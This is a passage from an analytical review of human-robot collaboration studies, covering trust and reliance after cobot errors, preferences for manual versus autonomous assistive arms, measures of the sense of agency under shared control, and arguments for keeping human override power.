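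The extra control presses did not override anyone either, because each member had sole control of one kind of movement and nobody could take over the speed from Alice. A person who doubts a teammate might well steer more nervously without rejecting the teammate's help.

Two other features of the experiment affect how far the result can be trusted. The researchers excluded 13 of the 23 all-human teams they had recruited, eight for technical faults and five because someone couldn't complete all three sessions, but only one of the 13 teams with Alice, so the remaining all-human teams may have been unusually committed. The scoring also magnified small differences, because a flight ended at the first missed ring. Ignoring that later rings were smaller, a team with a 95% chance of clearing each ring passes about 10 of the 15 rings in a flight on average, and a team with a 90% chance passes about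 7.

People in the teams with Alice also talked less, which Qin and colleagues think may explain their lower scores. Talking less can't be the whole reason, because the score gap was just as clear in flights where nobody was allowed to speak. People in these teams also had wider pupils and blinked more often. The researchers interpret this as higher arousal with either less engagement or more mental load, and those two would call for opposite remedies.

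The participants' ratings are better evidence that people misjudge a machine. After the first session, people who flew with Alice rated Alice less helpful, and less of a leader, than people in all-human teams rated their novice speed controller. By the third session, the ratings no longer differed appreciably, and trust in Alice had risen significantly from each session to the next. Yet Alice's teammates still pressed their controls more often than people in all-human teams, so growing trust didn't remove whatever caused the extra presses. A clearer test would give every team the same expert and tell half the teams that it was an AI.

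### A robot that people took for a human

An earlier set of experiments nearly reversed this design by using a machine that participants believed was human. In *Physical Collaboration of Human-Human and Human-Robot Teams*, Reed and Peshkin (2008) measured the forces that physically linked partners applied as they moved to a target. Pairs of people were faster than individuals, even though the partners considered each other a hindrance. The partners also took on different roles. For example, one might do more of the speeding up and the other more of the braking. They could only have negotiated these roles through touch, so they had divided the work without speaking and without noticing that it helped.

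The researchers then replaced one partner with a robot that reproduced human behaviour. Participants believed their partner was a person, but they did not take on a specialised role, and the pair was no faster than an individual. Reed, Patton and Peshkin (2007), in *Replicating Human-Human Physical Interaction*, had already reported the same failure with a robot programmed to play one of the usual roles. They had expected the person to take the complementary role, and concluded that people negotiate their roles very subtly.

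A person who keeps speeding up and braking when a partner is already doing one of those jobs is duplicating work, which counts as under-reliance. The most likely cause here is that the robot played its role without responding to the small pushes two people use to settle who does what. Distrust of machines can't explain the duplication, because participants didn't know their partner was a machine. Fear and a wish for control also seem unlikely, since people readily shared the work with a human partner. If the robot's lack of response is the cause, an engineer who sees workers duplicating a cobot's effort should examine how the cobot responds to touch before trying to persuade the workers to trust it.

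Reed and Peshkin also found that human partners kept pushing slightly against each other after they had stopped moving. They compare this to how a person tenses opposing muscles to stiffen an arm against disturbances. A person who pushes against a robot may therefore sometimes be steadying the object they share, and a researcher who counts all opposing force as resistance to the robot would overestimate under-reliance. However, the pairs could not effectively resist very brief disturbances together.

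### After the robot makes a mistake

Research on automation suggests that trust falls quickly after a failure and recovers slowly. *Analysing Stress and Perceived Safety in Human-Cobot Collaboration* (Biton, Cohen and Shoval, 2026) reviews some of this work, including a 2006 experiment by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson in which failures on tasks that people found easy sharply reduced trust and reliance. People may reason that a machine that fails at something easy must be worse at something hard. That inference is less reliable for robots than for people. For example, a robot arm may fumble a loose strap that a child could pick up, yet still place a heavy panel to the millimetre.

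Biton and colleagues had 80 engineering students do two tasks with a cobot. In one, the student and the cobot took turns adding blocks to a tower. In the other, they guided a ball along a projected path by pulling strings, with the student controlling one direction and the cobot the other. During some trials, the cobot stopped working, made a safe but unexpected movement (such as putting a block in the wrong place or pulling the ball the wrong way), or gave late, incomplete or contradictory messages about its status.

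The cobot's unexpected movements reduced people's feeling of safety the most and raised their stress the most, as estimated from variations in heart rate. Stoppages mainly made the cobot seem less reliable, and their effects on the body lasted after the event. Misleading messages raised stress moderately and added to mental workload. The paper also reports that combining spoken and visual signals helped trust recover.

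These results are plausible, but the paper gives no average scores, test statistics or effect sizes for them, and its abstract describes the findings on errors as preliminary. Readers can't tell whether an unexpected movement was much more stressful than a stoppage or barely more. Every participant experienced all three kinds of error, so a lasting reaction to one could have affected the response to the next. The physiological measures are also open to interpretation, since the researchers took higher bodily arousal as productive engagement when projected instructions raised it and people worked faster, but as stress when errors raised it.

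The experiment also measured trust but not reliance, so it doesn't show whether students became quicker to grab the ball back or began to avoid the cobot.

Whether it is an error to stop using a robot after one failure depends partly on how much of its work the person has already seen. By Laplace's rule, a new user who has watched a robot arm complete five successful carries should estimate its chance of success at 6/7, or about 0.86. If the next carry fails, the estimate falls to 6/8, or 0.75. If the arm is worth relying on only when its chance of success is at least 0.8, the new user is right to stop relying on it for now. A colleague who has seen 45 successes in 50 carries should lower their estimate only from about 0.88 to 0.87 after the same failure, so avoiding the arm would be an overreaction.

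The newcomer's caution can last too long, though. Three more successes would bring the estimate back above 0.8, but someone who carries every panel by hand never sees them. A complacent user can learn from broken panels, but someone who avoids the robot gets no similar correction, because they don't see the time they could have saved. It may therefore be worth letting the arm carry a few cheap panels, at a small expected loss, to find out how good it is.

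An error can also change how much harm a person expects from a failure. Suppose the arm swings unexpectedly towards the fitter's shoulder. It may still succeed nine times in ten, but the fitter now thinks that a failure could injure someone. If this raises the fitter's estimate of the average loss from a failure from 4 minutes to the equivalent of 19, the threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.95, and the arm's success rate of 0.9 is no longer high enough. Whether the fitter's fear is reasonable depends on whether the arm could really hit someone. In Biton and colleagues' experiment, the movements were safe, but the students could judge this only from the cobot's behaviour.

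Misleading status messages can justify intervention even when the robot is acting correctly. If the arm's display shows a left turn and the arm turns right, the fitter can't know whether the display or the movement is wrong. Stopping the arm is then reasonable, even though it may interrupt a carry that was going well.

### When the easier arm was less satisfying

Stronger evidence that some people prefer control comes from people who need a robot's help every day. *How Autonomy Impacts Performance And Satisfaction* reports a pilot study of ten people with spinal cord injuries who used a wheelchair-mounted robot arm to pick up and place objects. According to the Assistive Robotics Lab at UCF, participants trained and took tests over three weeks. They controlled the arm either manually or through a supervised autonomous mode, in which the arm used its own sensors to find an object, grasp it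 and bring it back.

Wired's *Quadriplegics Prefer Robot Arms on Manual, not Automatic* (2010) reports that a robot arm did better on every quantitative measure of performance when it ran autonomously than when users controlled it manually, but users were less satisfied with the autonomous arm because it was too easy. Aman Behal, who led the project, had expected the satisfaction survey to be a minor addition to the performance data, but the result made his team rethink the whole project.

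The finding matters because the autonomous arm was better at the job and its users clearly needed help. But it doesn't quite support Wired's headline. The study gave each of two small groups a different mode and compared how satisfied they were with it. Nobody tried both modes, so the study didn't measure which one people would choose. With ten participants, one or two who were hard to please could also have noticeably changed a group's average.

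Behal himself attributed users' preference for manual control more to boredom than to a desire for control. He compared the arm to a robot vacuum cleaner and said that anyone who had to supervise one would soon be frustrated. Supervising a robot takes attention and offers little to do. If that was the main problem, users might have been happy with an arm that needed no watching, or with one that left them an interesting part of the task. Preferring manual control to dull supervision doesn't show that they would also prefer it to being free to do something else.

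The same issue arises with feeding, a more personal task. A feeding robot has to decide how to pick up a bite, when to offer it and how to bring it to the person's mouth. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) asked people with mobility impairments how much of this they wanted the robot to do by itself, given the risk of errors. Participants did not prefer a partly autonomous robot to one with little autonomy. This counts against the assumption that people who can't feed themselves will want as much automation as possible, though it doesn't show that they preferred to do more themselves. Karim and colleagues (2023) also note that users in several studies of robot-assisted feeding did not always like full autonomy best.

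People are cautious with a feeding robot partly because of ordinary risks. A fork that arrives at the wrong moment can hurt, and something unexpected will eventually happen during a meal, so a way to step in is useful. But people also care about what they eat next and when, and whether they can finish a sentence first. A robot that chose every bite perfectly by some nutritional or mechanical standard would still take those decisions away from them.

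### Who leads?

People in workplaces and laboratories often say they want to lead, but they differ in what they want to lead. Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues had 48 people, nearly all university students, work with a mobile robot to arrange coloured blocks in a pattern. Participants had 45 seconds to memorise the pattern and then received a copy in which some colours were uncertain. They could choose blocks for themselves or assign them to the robot, which could also assign blocks to them. In interviews afterwards, 37 leaned towards leading and seven towards following.

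The robot in this experiment always knew the correct pattern, but it was noticeably slower than the participants, so those who insisted on choosing were not necessarily under-relying on it. One participant said that the robot made up for their mental weaknesses and they made up for its physical ones. Three others started placing blocks quickly because they were afraid of forgetting the pattern. Taking most of the blocks was sensible for people who were faster than the robot and whose memory was fading. Some said they would have left more to the robot if the task had been longer or the blocks further apart, even if it had taken more time.

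Participants chose fewer blocks for themselves on the hardest pattern, which Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues interpret as greater reliance on the robot when people doubted their own ability. That fits the confidence hypothesis, but the robot's software also took back the lead when people made mistakes, and they made more mistakes on this pattern than on the other two they did with the robot. The researchers had also deliberately made it awkward to reject an assignment, by requiring participants to accept the block on the tablet and then record it as returned. Some of the apparent willingness to follow may have come from the robot assigning more and people finding it troublesome to refuse.

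In *Decision-making authority, team efficiency and human worker satisfaction in mixed human-robot teams* (2015), Gombolay and colleagues varied whether a person or a robot assigned the parts of an assembly job to members of a team. The robot allocated the work better, and people preferred to let it do so. But when people assigned the work, they tended to give themselves a disproportionate share if the team included a robot.

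The two results are compatible. Scheduling is a chore for many people, and a good schedule benefits everyone on the team without making anyone feel ordered around by a machine. Deciding which block to pick up next is closer to doing the job itself. Similarly, people in Mol and colleagues' polishing experiment felt only slightly less autonomous when the robot pressed the tool down, but much less when it decided where the tool went. However, participants in an assembly study that Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues cite preferred to keep decision-making authority and do the cognitive work themselves, so these results don't show that workers in general want a robot to plan for them.

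People's stated preferences can also differ from their choices. Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues describe a study in which participants felt more in control of a household robot when it was semi-autonomous. For carrying biscuits from the kitchen to the living room, they leaned towards the fully autonomous robot, contrary to their stated preference, apparently because it saved them effort. By contrast, when participants in *Preserving Sense of Agency* ranked robots with different levels of autonomy, they had a significantly stronger preference for control in high-risk tasks, such as making a snack for a child with allergies.

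People who want more control when the stakes are higher may care only about the result. Under the threshold rule, a robot must be more reliable when failure would cause a larger loss, so such a person may let a robot clear plastic bottles from a table but stop it from picking up a wine glass. Tasks where little can go wrong, like carrying biscuits, are a better test of whether people value control in itself. When the task was carrying biscuits, people seem to have valued control less than they said.

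### When is it a mistake to refuse help?

If doing a task is itself one of a person's goals, refusing a robot's help may not be under-reliance, even when the work takes longer or is less accurate. For example, someone can know that a bread machine works well and still knead by hand because they want to do the kneading themselves.

The threshold rule can include this. Let c be what it is worth to the person to perform the action themselves, in the same units as G and L. They should then rely on the robot only when

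pG − (1 − p)L > c.

An arm that succeeds nine times in ten saves an average of half a minute per panel. A fitter who would give up more time than that to place each panel by hand is right to refuse the arm. If the time the fitter would give up (c) is as large as the time a successful placement saves (G), even a perfect arm isn't worth using.

A large enough c would justify any refusal, including one that really comes from ignorance or fear, so a stated wish for control is not enough to show that a refusal is reasonable. One check is to tell the person how much time the refusal adds. Half a minute per panel over forty panels comes to 20 minutes, and a fitter who hears this may decide that they would rather go home early. If they understand the figure, have tried both ways of working and still prefer to place the panels themselves, nobody has good grounds to call that choice an error.

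None of the studies above checked preferences this thoroughly. The people who flew with Alice could not choose how much to leave to their teammate. The people with spinal cord injuries used the mode the researchers gave them. The students arranging blocks could choose, but the robot could also take the lead back. Together, these studies show that better performance doesn't guarantee satisfaction, and that many people say they want to lead. They don't show how much time or accuracy people would knowingly give up to keep control.

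People can also refuse a robot's help because they need the practice. A stroke patient who turns down help with an arm movement may finish the exercise more slowly but practise the effort that recovery seems to require. A fitter might carry one panel in ten by hand to stay able to take over from the robot arm. If carrying a panel by hand adds half a minute, the average delay is three seconds per panel, which is worthwhile if it prevents even an occasional accident.

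Fear is harder to classify. If a robot arm frightens someone, working beside it is unpleasant even if it is perfectly safe, so they have a real interest in avoiding it. But unlike a love of handiwork, a fear is usually something people would rather not have, and it may fade after a few uneventful hours with the arm moving slowly. Someone may be right to refuse today, but if they never try again, they may miss out on help they would have come to value.

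Personal preference is also a weaker reason for manual control when other people bear the consequences. A person who feeds themselves slowly with a manually controlled arm mostly uses up their own time. A fitter who insists on steering a heavy panel over a colleague's head, when the arm would do it more safely, puts the colleague at greater risk. The fitter's enjoyment may justify losing a few minutes, but it gives the colleague no reason to accept more danger.

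## What happens to a person's sense of agency as the robot does more?

People who turn down a robot's help to stay in control rely partly on their sense of agency, the feeling of being in control, which does not match their actual control very closely. This feeling usually weakens as a robot takes over more of a movement. But light help often leaves it intact, and help that improves people's performance without visibly contradicting them can make them feel more in control than they did alone.

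### What the feeling depends on

Most of this research starts from the comparator model, which holds that whenever the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also predicts how the movement will look and feel, then compares that prediction with what the person sees and feels. When they match, the person feels that they caused the movement. A mismatch weakens that feeling. Suppose a fitter pushes a panel to the left and expects it to swing 10 cm. If it does, the fitter should feel that they moved it, even if the robot arm supplied most of the force. If it swings 30 cm, or starts half a second late, they should feel that something else moved it.

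The comparison can't be the whole explanation, because people also revise their sense of control after the event. In *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe, 2018), participants steered a dot to a square that changed unpredictably between white and blue. Reaching the square counted as a success if it was white at that moment and as a failure if it was blue, so the steering felt almost the same whether it ended in success or failure. Participants still reported more control over the dot after a success.

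*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) describes a theory called cue integration, which allows for both effects. In this theory, people combine the comparison with other clues, such as how well the task went and whether they know a machine was helping, and give more weight to whichever seems more reliable at the time.

### Ratings and time estimates

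The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is with a questionnaire. People typically rate how far they agree that the robot moved as if it were obeying their will, or that they caused the movement they saw. These ratings measure a judgement about control, and people usually give them after the movement has ended, so the result and anything they know about the machine can affect their answers.

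Intentional binding is an attempt to measure the sense of agency without asking people about it. A person presses a button, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the delay. People tend to give shorter estimates when their own action caused the tone. If the real delay is 500 milliseconds and someone estimates 440, they have shortened it by 60. Researchers take more shortening as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

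This interpretation is in doubt. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) cites an experiment in which people passively watched a virtual-reality copy of their own arm press a key. These people also perceived the interval as shorter, although they had not acted. Other research cited in the paper found that the shortening grows with the probability that one event caused the other, which would mean that binding measures perceived cause and effect rather than intention. Many older experiments also compared voluntary action with no action, and these conditions differ in more than agency.

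Binding is also awkward to use as a measure at work, because it requires an event that follows an action after a noticeable delay. Adding such delays while a person and a robot carry an object together would make them carry it less well.

### Steering an arm at five levels of help

In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025), 24 people used a joystick to move a robot arm towards a small can. Software blended the direction of each person's command with its own, and the robot's share, α, was set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The joystick alone controlled the speed, so at α = 1 the arm went straight to the can whichever way the person pushed the stick, but it moved only while they were pushing.

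Ratings on all four statements about agency fell as α rose. The drops from 0 to 0.25 and from 0.75 to 1 were not significant, but the differences between all other pairs of levels were. Most of the loss therefore came in the middle of the range. People could generally notice a difference in α of 0.2 between two attempts, but most judged attempts that differed by 0.1 to be equal.

Higher agency ratings went with longer, less efficient paths (r = 0.52). Collier and colleagues describe this as a possible trade-off between feeling in control and performing well. However, α affected both the ratings and the paths. At high values, the robot took the arm along a nearly straight line and people felt less in control than at low values, where they wandered more. That would produce the correlation even if, at any given α, the people who felt most in control also took the shortest paths. The calculation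 also treats the 120 ratings as independent, although each person gave five of them.

More help was better because the robot's target was always the object the person wanted. If the robot had aimed for the wrong object, its help would probably have worsened both the path and the person's feeling of control.

The participants then picked up a water bottle and a golf ball on a tee, with a dial that let them set α at any time. In 53.6% of the 192 trials, the average setting was at or near 0.5. This may be weak evidence of what people prefer, because the dial started at 0.5 in every trial. In two thirds of the trials, participants did not change the setting after the start. Collier and colleagues suspect that operating the dial while steering took too much mental effort.

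The trials in which people moved far from the default are more informative. The average setting was near 1, where the earlier group ratings of agency had been lowest, in about 20.3% of all trials. It was at 0, where those ratings had been highest, in only 4.7%. People were under no time pressure, so they may simply have wanted an easier task. Starting the dial at a random setting each time would better measure what people prefer.

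### An indicator that software could calculate live

A robot that adjusted its help to protect someone's sense of agency couldn't keep stopping to ask for a rating. Collier and colleagues suggest using the disagreement angle instead, which is the angle between the direction the user commands and the direction the arm moves. The software already has both directions, so it can calculate the angle many times a second. This measure fits the comparator model if the command reasonably represents what the person expects to happen.

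In the experiment, people rated their agency below the neutral point in most of the attempts with large average angles. This is encouraging, but Collier and colleagues report no statistic for the relationship. A higher α also tends to increase the angle and lower the ratings, so the two could be related even if the angle doesn't cause the loss of agency. Collier and colleagues argue that the angle should reflect the immediate feeling of agency more than the later judgement, but they compared it only with ratings, which measure the judgement.

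The angle also doesn't include speed, so it wouldn't capture any loss of control that people feel when the arm moves in the right direction but too slowly. It would also overstate the mismatch if people had learned what to expect from the robot. After an hour with an arm that always straightens their path, for example, they may predict the straightened path.

When a user happens to push exactly along the robot's path, the angle is zero at every α, including 1, where the direction of their push makes no difference. The angle may correctly indicate the user's sense of agency in this case, since nothing contradicts what they expected, but it would be a poor indicator of whether they could change where the arm goes.

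### Drilling with a robot on the other end of the drill

In *Beyond Task Performance*, Kille, Robens and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which people felt the robot's help in their hands. They attached a cordless drill to a robot arm and had people drill rows of eight holes in wooden boards. The holes had to be level with each other, evenly spaced and angled downwards by 15 degrees. In three of the four modes, virtual springs pulled the drill towards the right position and angle as it neared the board. The springs were soft in the light mode and stiff in the firm mode. Each person drilled four boards in every mode, and the order of the modes varied between people. The analysis covers 26 people, 24 of them men and nearly all in their twenties.

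The researchers measured agency and flow. Flow is absorption in a task whose difficulty matches the person's skill. The table shows the average score for each on a 7-point scale.

| | No guidance | Light | Medium | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of agency | 3.99 | 5.21 | 4.69 | 3.26 |
| Flow | 4.25 | 5.23 | 5.06 | 4.40 |
| Time per board (seconds) | 41.6 | 34.4 | 35.3 | 38.6 |
| Drill weight carried by the robot (kg) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

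Agency and flow were both highest with light guidance. The paper groups light and medium guidance together as a medium level of automation. Agency was significantly lower with firm guidance than with light or medium guidance, and significantly lower with no guidance than with light guidance. The differences in time were not significant.

Accuracy, by contrast, kept improving as support increased. The drill's angle improved most clearly (r = −0.44 between support and error) and the level of the holes improved somewhat (r = −0.27), but their spacing did not become more consistent. People didn't seem to value the gains from medium to firm guidance much. They rated their satisfaction with the result at 3.77 without guidance and 4.85 with either medium or firm guidance.

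People's feeling that the drill was part of their body followed a slightly different pattern, rising from 2.63 without guidance to 3.55 with light guidance and 3.62 with medium guidance. In *Breathe with Me*, Wald, Maimon and colleagues (2025) point out that people can have a sense of ownership over a moving body part without a sense of agency, or the reverse, so people may not feel they control a tool that feels like part of their hand.

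### Why one study found a decline and the other a peak

Kille and colleagues attribute the peak to how closely the result matches what the person predicted. Holding a drill at exactly 15 degrees is difficult, so people working without guidance often miss the angle they intended. Light guidance brings the hole closer to that angle without an obvious tug, and this match makes people feel that they did it themselves. With firm guidance, the robot overrides small movements that the person intended. This explanation fits the comparator model. It could also explain why the joystick study found no peak, since a person steering towards a can without help still sees the arm go roughly where they point it.

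But the peak depends entirely on the mode without guidance, in which people also had to hold up most of the weight. The robot carried only 0.5 kg of the drill and its sensors in that mode, leaving about 2 kg to the person. In the other three modes it carried everything, and the drill floated if the person let go. Going from no guidance to light guidance therefore relieved people of about 20 newtons of weight, while the spring that moved the drill up or down in the light mode pulled with less than 2 newtons when the drill was 1 cm off its line.

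People who struggle to hold up a heavy drill may well feel that it doesn't do what they want, so relief from the weight alone could have raised their ratings. To separate this effect from that of guidance, the experiment needed a mode in which the robot carried the full weight but gave no guidance. If people had rated their agency in that mode at 5.3 or higher, the peak would have disappeared. The mode without guidance that the experiment did use also differed from using an ordinary drill, because people still had to push the robot arm around.

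Across the three modes in which the robot carried the same weight, agency ratings fell from 5.21 to 4.69 to 3.26. Agency also fell in the joystick study, though the loss at α = 0.25 was not significant. Both sets of ratings are therefore consistent with light help reducing people's sense of agency a little and heavy help reducing it a lot. It remains uncertain whether light guidance adds anything.

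*The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) describes a screen-based experiment by Coyle and colleagues that found a similar pattern using time estimates. People clicked on targets while a computer helped them aim the mouse. Binding persisted with mild help but weakened significantly with medium and high levels, and people were aware that the level of help varied.

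### Grip force

Kille and colleagues also measured how hard people gripped the drill. Grip loosened as support increased (r = −0.30), and a firmer grip went weakly with a stronger sense of agency (r = 0.20, or about 4% of the variation). This link between grip and agency appeared only when the researchers ranked each person's four modes from firmest to loosest grip, because people differ so much in how hard they hold a tool.

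The extra weight complicates this result too. A heavy drill needs a firmer grip, so the mode without guidance combined a firm grip with a fairly low sense of agency, which may have hidden a closer relationship between the two in the other modes. A loose grip is also ambiguous. The person may have given up trying to influence the drill, they may have relaxed because the work is going well, or their muscles may have begun to slack. Grip sensors can take readings without interrupting the task, but software that treated every loosened grip as lost agency would sometimes withdraw help that a person was happy with.

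### A push in the right direction

Endo, Fröhner and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of External Force on Agency in Physical Human-Machine Interaction*, tested how the direction of a robot's push affects people's sense of agency. Twenty-two people moved a handle 15 cm to one of three targets. A motor briefly pushed the handle with up to 10 newtons of force, towards the correct target in some blocks of trials and towards a wrong one in others. People reported stronger agency when the motor pushed towards the correct target, even though they contributed less to the movement.

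People rated their agency higher with a correct push than with a wrong one, but not higher than with no push. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ratings were 0.76 with no push, 0.68 with a correct push and 0.56 with a wrong one. Only the difference between no push and a wrong push was clearly significant, which shows that people dislike being pushed the wrong way. The difference between correct and wrong pushes fell just short of significance (p < .07 after correction). People also supplied only slightly less of the force that moved the handle when the push was correct (77.4%) than when it was wrong (80.3%).

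The time estimates followed a different order from the ratings. The cursor lagged behind the handle by 300 to 700 milliseconds, and people underestimated the lag by an average of 78 milliseconds with a correct push, 56 with no push and 47 with a wrong one. These averages suggest that help strengthened binding, but the overall effect of the push was not significant (p = .115), and the pattern disappeared at the longest lag. When ratings and binding disagree, neither measure can establish what people felt.

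The timing of help affects people's sense of agency, as does its direction. *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* describes a robotic aid that reacts when an object slips in the user's grasp. The aid lowered people's sense of agency, but less so when it waited 400 or 500 milliseconds, about as long as users took to react. Waiting longer seemed to lower agency again. A few people reported high agency and did not notice the help when it coincided with their own reaction, perhaps because they mistook the robot's movement for their own. This confusion is more striking than it would be with help on a screen, because people could physically feel the robot's help.

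Even well-aimed help can reduce a person's sense of agency. In *Promoting Motor Variability During Robotic Assistance Enhances Motor Learning of Dynamic Tasks*, people practised controlling a pendulum with a robot's help, and their sense of agency fell under every type of assistance tested. People whose sense of agency rose more from before training to shortly afterwards also tended to improve more, but the stronger correlations depended on a few data points.

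### Does it matter that the partner is a machine?

The amount, direction and timing of help explain most of the results so far, but people may also feel less in control simply because their partner is a machine. Grynszpan and colleagues (2019) linked two people through force-feedback handles, so each could feel the other's pushes, and sometimes replaced one of them with a computer without telling the other. According to Woolford and Suzuki, participants could believe the computer was human, yet their binding was weaker than with a real human partner. Grynszpan and colleagues concluded that people respond to physical cues from a human partner without recognising them. Reed and Peshkin's participants likewise failed to settle into complementary roles with a robot they took for a person.

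Woolford and Suzuki's own experiment did not find this difference. Two people sat on either side of a screen and moved handles that jointly controlled one cursor, which stayed at the midpoint between their positions. Springs pulled their hands towards each other whenever their positions diverged. They pressed a virtual button together and then estimated the delay before a tone. In other blocks, each person worked alone or with a computer partner. Binding was no stronger with a human partner than with the computer or alone. But human pairs showed two patterns that did not appear with the computer. People who reported more agency also showed stronger binding, and the pairs' movements showed a leader and a follower.

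The two experiments used different comparisons. Grynszpan and colleagues included trials with no action, while Woolford and Suzuki compared joint action with individual action on the same equipment, which is a closer match. But Woolford and Suzuki always ran their blocks in the same order, and participants rated their agency only once per condition, at the end of the session. The evidence that a machine partner weakens the sense of agency in hands-on work is therefore divided, and the doubts about binding as a measure apply equally to both experiments because both relied on it.

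Studies without physical contact have had mixed results on whether a human-like robot helps preserve a person's sense of agency. In *Modulations of one’s sense of agency during human–machine interactions* (Sahaï, Caspar and colleagues, 2023), 28 people shared a reaction task with another human or a machine. Their sense of agency was much lower with a bare motor than with a human, and a humanoid robot restored some of it. *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces ones own sense of agency* (Ciardo, 2020) compared a robot with an air pump and a human, and linked a lower feeling of control to seeing the robot as an agent with intentions. People may find a partner that seems to have intentions easier to predict, which would strengthen their sense of agency, but they can also hold it responsible, which would weaken it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the task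 calls for coordination or for deciding who acts.

### Taking credit for the machine's work

The clearest examples of help strengthening the sense of agency come from continuous tasks on a screen. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) had people use two keys to direct a moving dot into a square. When assisting, the computer ignored any command that would have sent the dot the wrong way. People performed better and felt more in control with this assistance, even though the computer discarded many of their commands.

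People in this case may not have noticed the help, but Ueda and colleagues report that Inoue, Takeda and Kimura found the same increase in 2017 when participants knew they were being assisted. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of research on agency with machines, also cites experiments in which people's judgements of control followed their performance even though they knew it was largely due to outside factors.

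Ueda and colleagues measured the extent of this in two experiments with 30 people each. Participants used a joystick to keep a thin cursor at the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably across a screen. They were not told that the computer reduced the distance between the cursor and the centre by a set percentage. With the help set at 33%, a cursor that would have been 100 pixels off under the person's own control appeared 67 pixels off. This is the same weighted average as in a blended robot arm, applied to positions, with the percentage as α.

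People felt more in control with 33% help than with none. Their ratings of control at 66%, 80%, 85% and 90% help did not differ significantly from their ratings without help, and fell below that level only at 95% and 100%. They rated their own performance higher as the help increased. When the computer instead enlarged the error by 66%, people felt less in control. Ueda and colleagues conclude that leaving operators a small contribution may be enough to maintain their sense of agency.

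In the joystick study with a robot arm, by contrast, people had already lost much of their sense of agency at α = 0.5. The comparator model suggests this was because the robot arm could visibly leave the direction in which a person was pushing it. On the screen, the person and the computer were always aiming at the same point, so a correction moved the cursor towards where the person wanted it. At 90% help, someone whose tracking was 20 pixels off would see the cursor shift by only 18 pixels on a screen 2,560 pixels wide. People in the robot arm study had also been told about the assistance and had practised with it. A shared target may also explain why Genua and colleagues' participants still felt in control when the robot did most of the movement.

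People seem to find it harder to claim a machine's help as their own when it takes over a whole step. Ueda and colleagues describe a 2012 flight simulation by Berberian and colleagues in which avoiding a collision meant choosing a new heading, entering it and executing it. As the computer took over more of these steps, participants felt less and less that they had avoided the collision themselves. They made no continuous movement in which the computer's contribution could go unnoticed.

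People can even feel some control where they have none. In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* (Nakashima and Kumada, 2022), people pressed a key to stop a moving circle near a goal, and were told that in some trials it would stop by itself. In half of these automatic trials, the circle flashed white when they pressed the key. They felt more responsible for stopping it when it flashed, although the key had no effect on where it stopped.

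### What self-credit does to reliance

Kille and colleagues suggest that a strong sense of agency reduces over-reliance and complacency, citing Wen and colleagues' experiment. But people in that experiment felt more in control while the computer was overriding their input. If people credit themselves with what the machine did, feeling in control could make over-reliance harder to notice. A fitter who believes they are steering the panel has no reason to check the robot's steering. They might also report low trust in the robot on a questionnaire, because they don't think they are relying on it.

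The risk is greatest when the help stops. At 90% help in the tracking task, a visible error of 10 pixels means the person's own control is 100 pixels off. The recordings Ueda and colleagues show from one participant suggest that the participant's own tracking drifted further from the target as the help increased, while the cursor stayed close to it. This resembles motor slacking. If a cobot corrected a fitter's positioning in the same way, a panel that looked 3 mm off its line could be 3 cm off when the cobot let go, and the fitter would have felt no warning.

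Self-credit can also cause under-reliance when people choose whether to have help at all. Suppose a fitter places 90% of panels correctly alone and 98% with a robot's light guidance. If they attribute half of the improvement to their own growing skill, they will believe they can now place 94% correctly alone. Like the overconfident fitter in the earlier example, they may then turn down a fully automatic arm that would have saved them time. They may also switch off the guidance, expecting their success rate to fall by 4 percentage points rather than 8.

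These consequences are predictions, because none of the experiments gave people such a choice after they had worked with help. An experimenter could test them by having people work with help, asking them to predict their next unaided score, and then switching off the help. The gap between the predicted and actual scores would show how much of the machine's work they had counted as their own.

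## Why does it matter morally that the person keeps agency?

There are four main arguments that it matters whether the fitter or the robot arm steers a panel into place on a wall, even if the panel ends up in the right place either way. They are based on safety, people's right to direct their own bodies, fairness in blame and the value of skilled work. All four concern real agency, so a mere feeling of control doesn't satisfy any of them. None of them implies that the person should do most of the work.

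### Catching the robot's errors

The safety argument runs as follows.

1. A robot that shares a task with people will sometimes make an error that could injure someone or ruin the work.
2. The robot's software and its other safeguards will miss some of these errors.
3. A person at the scene can catch some of the rest, but only if they notice the error in time and have the power to stop or redirect the robot.
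4. People who work with such robots should therefore keep that power, along with the conditions they need to use it.

The main objection is that people are bad at overseeing robots. After a robot's long run of successes, many people miss its errors even while they seem to be checking. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a speaker who complains that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about an AI system once somebody is watching it. A manager who leaves out a sensor because they trust the operator to notice any problem has made the work more dangerous.

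People also cause accidents by overriding a robot that was right. Suppose the robot errs in a share q of its actions and the person catches a share c of those errors. The person also wrongly overrides a share w of the robot's good actions, and each wrong override does as much damage as a robot error. The power to override then prevents more damage than it causes only if

qc > (1 − q)w.

If a person catches half of a robot's errors and the robot errs once in 100 actions, the person must wrongly override fewer than about 1 in 200 good actions to prevent more errors than they cause. If the robot errs once in 1,000 actions, the limit is about 1 in 2,000. Overrides therefore become harder to justify on safety grounds as the robot improves.

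But most needless interventions do far less damage than this. Stopping a slow panel for no reason usually wastes a few seconds, so a stop button can be worth having even if people press it needlessly much of the time. People also fail in different ways from cameras. If low sun hides a pillar from the camera, the software that plans a route from its images can't detect the mistake, but the fitter may see the pillar. A second kind of sensor might detect it too, though, without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people. The safety argument therefore supports only as much human control as prevents accidents, and gives no reason to keep a person involved once a robot works more safely without one.

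### Being moved without agreeing to it

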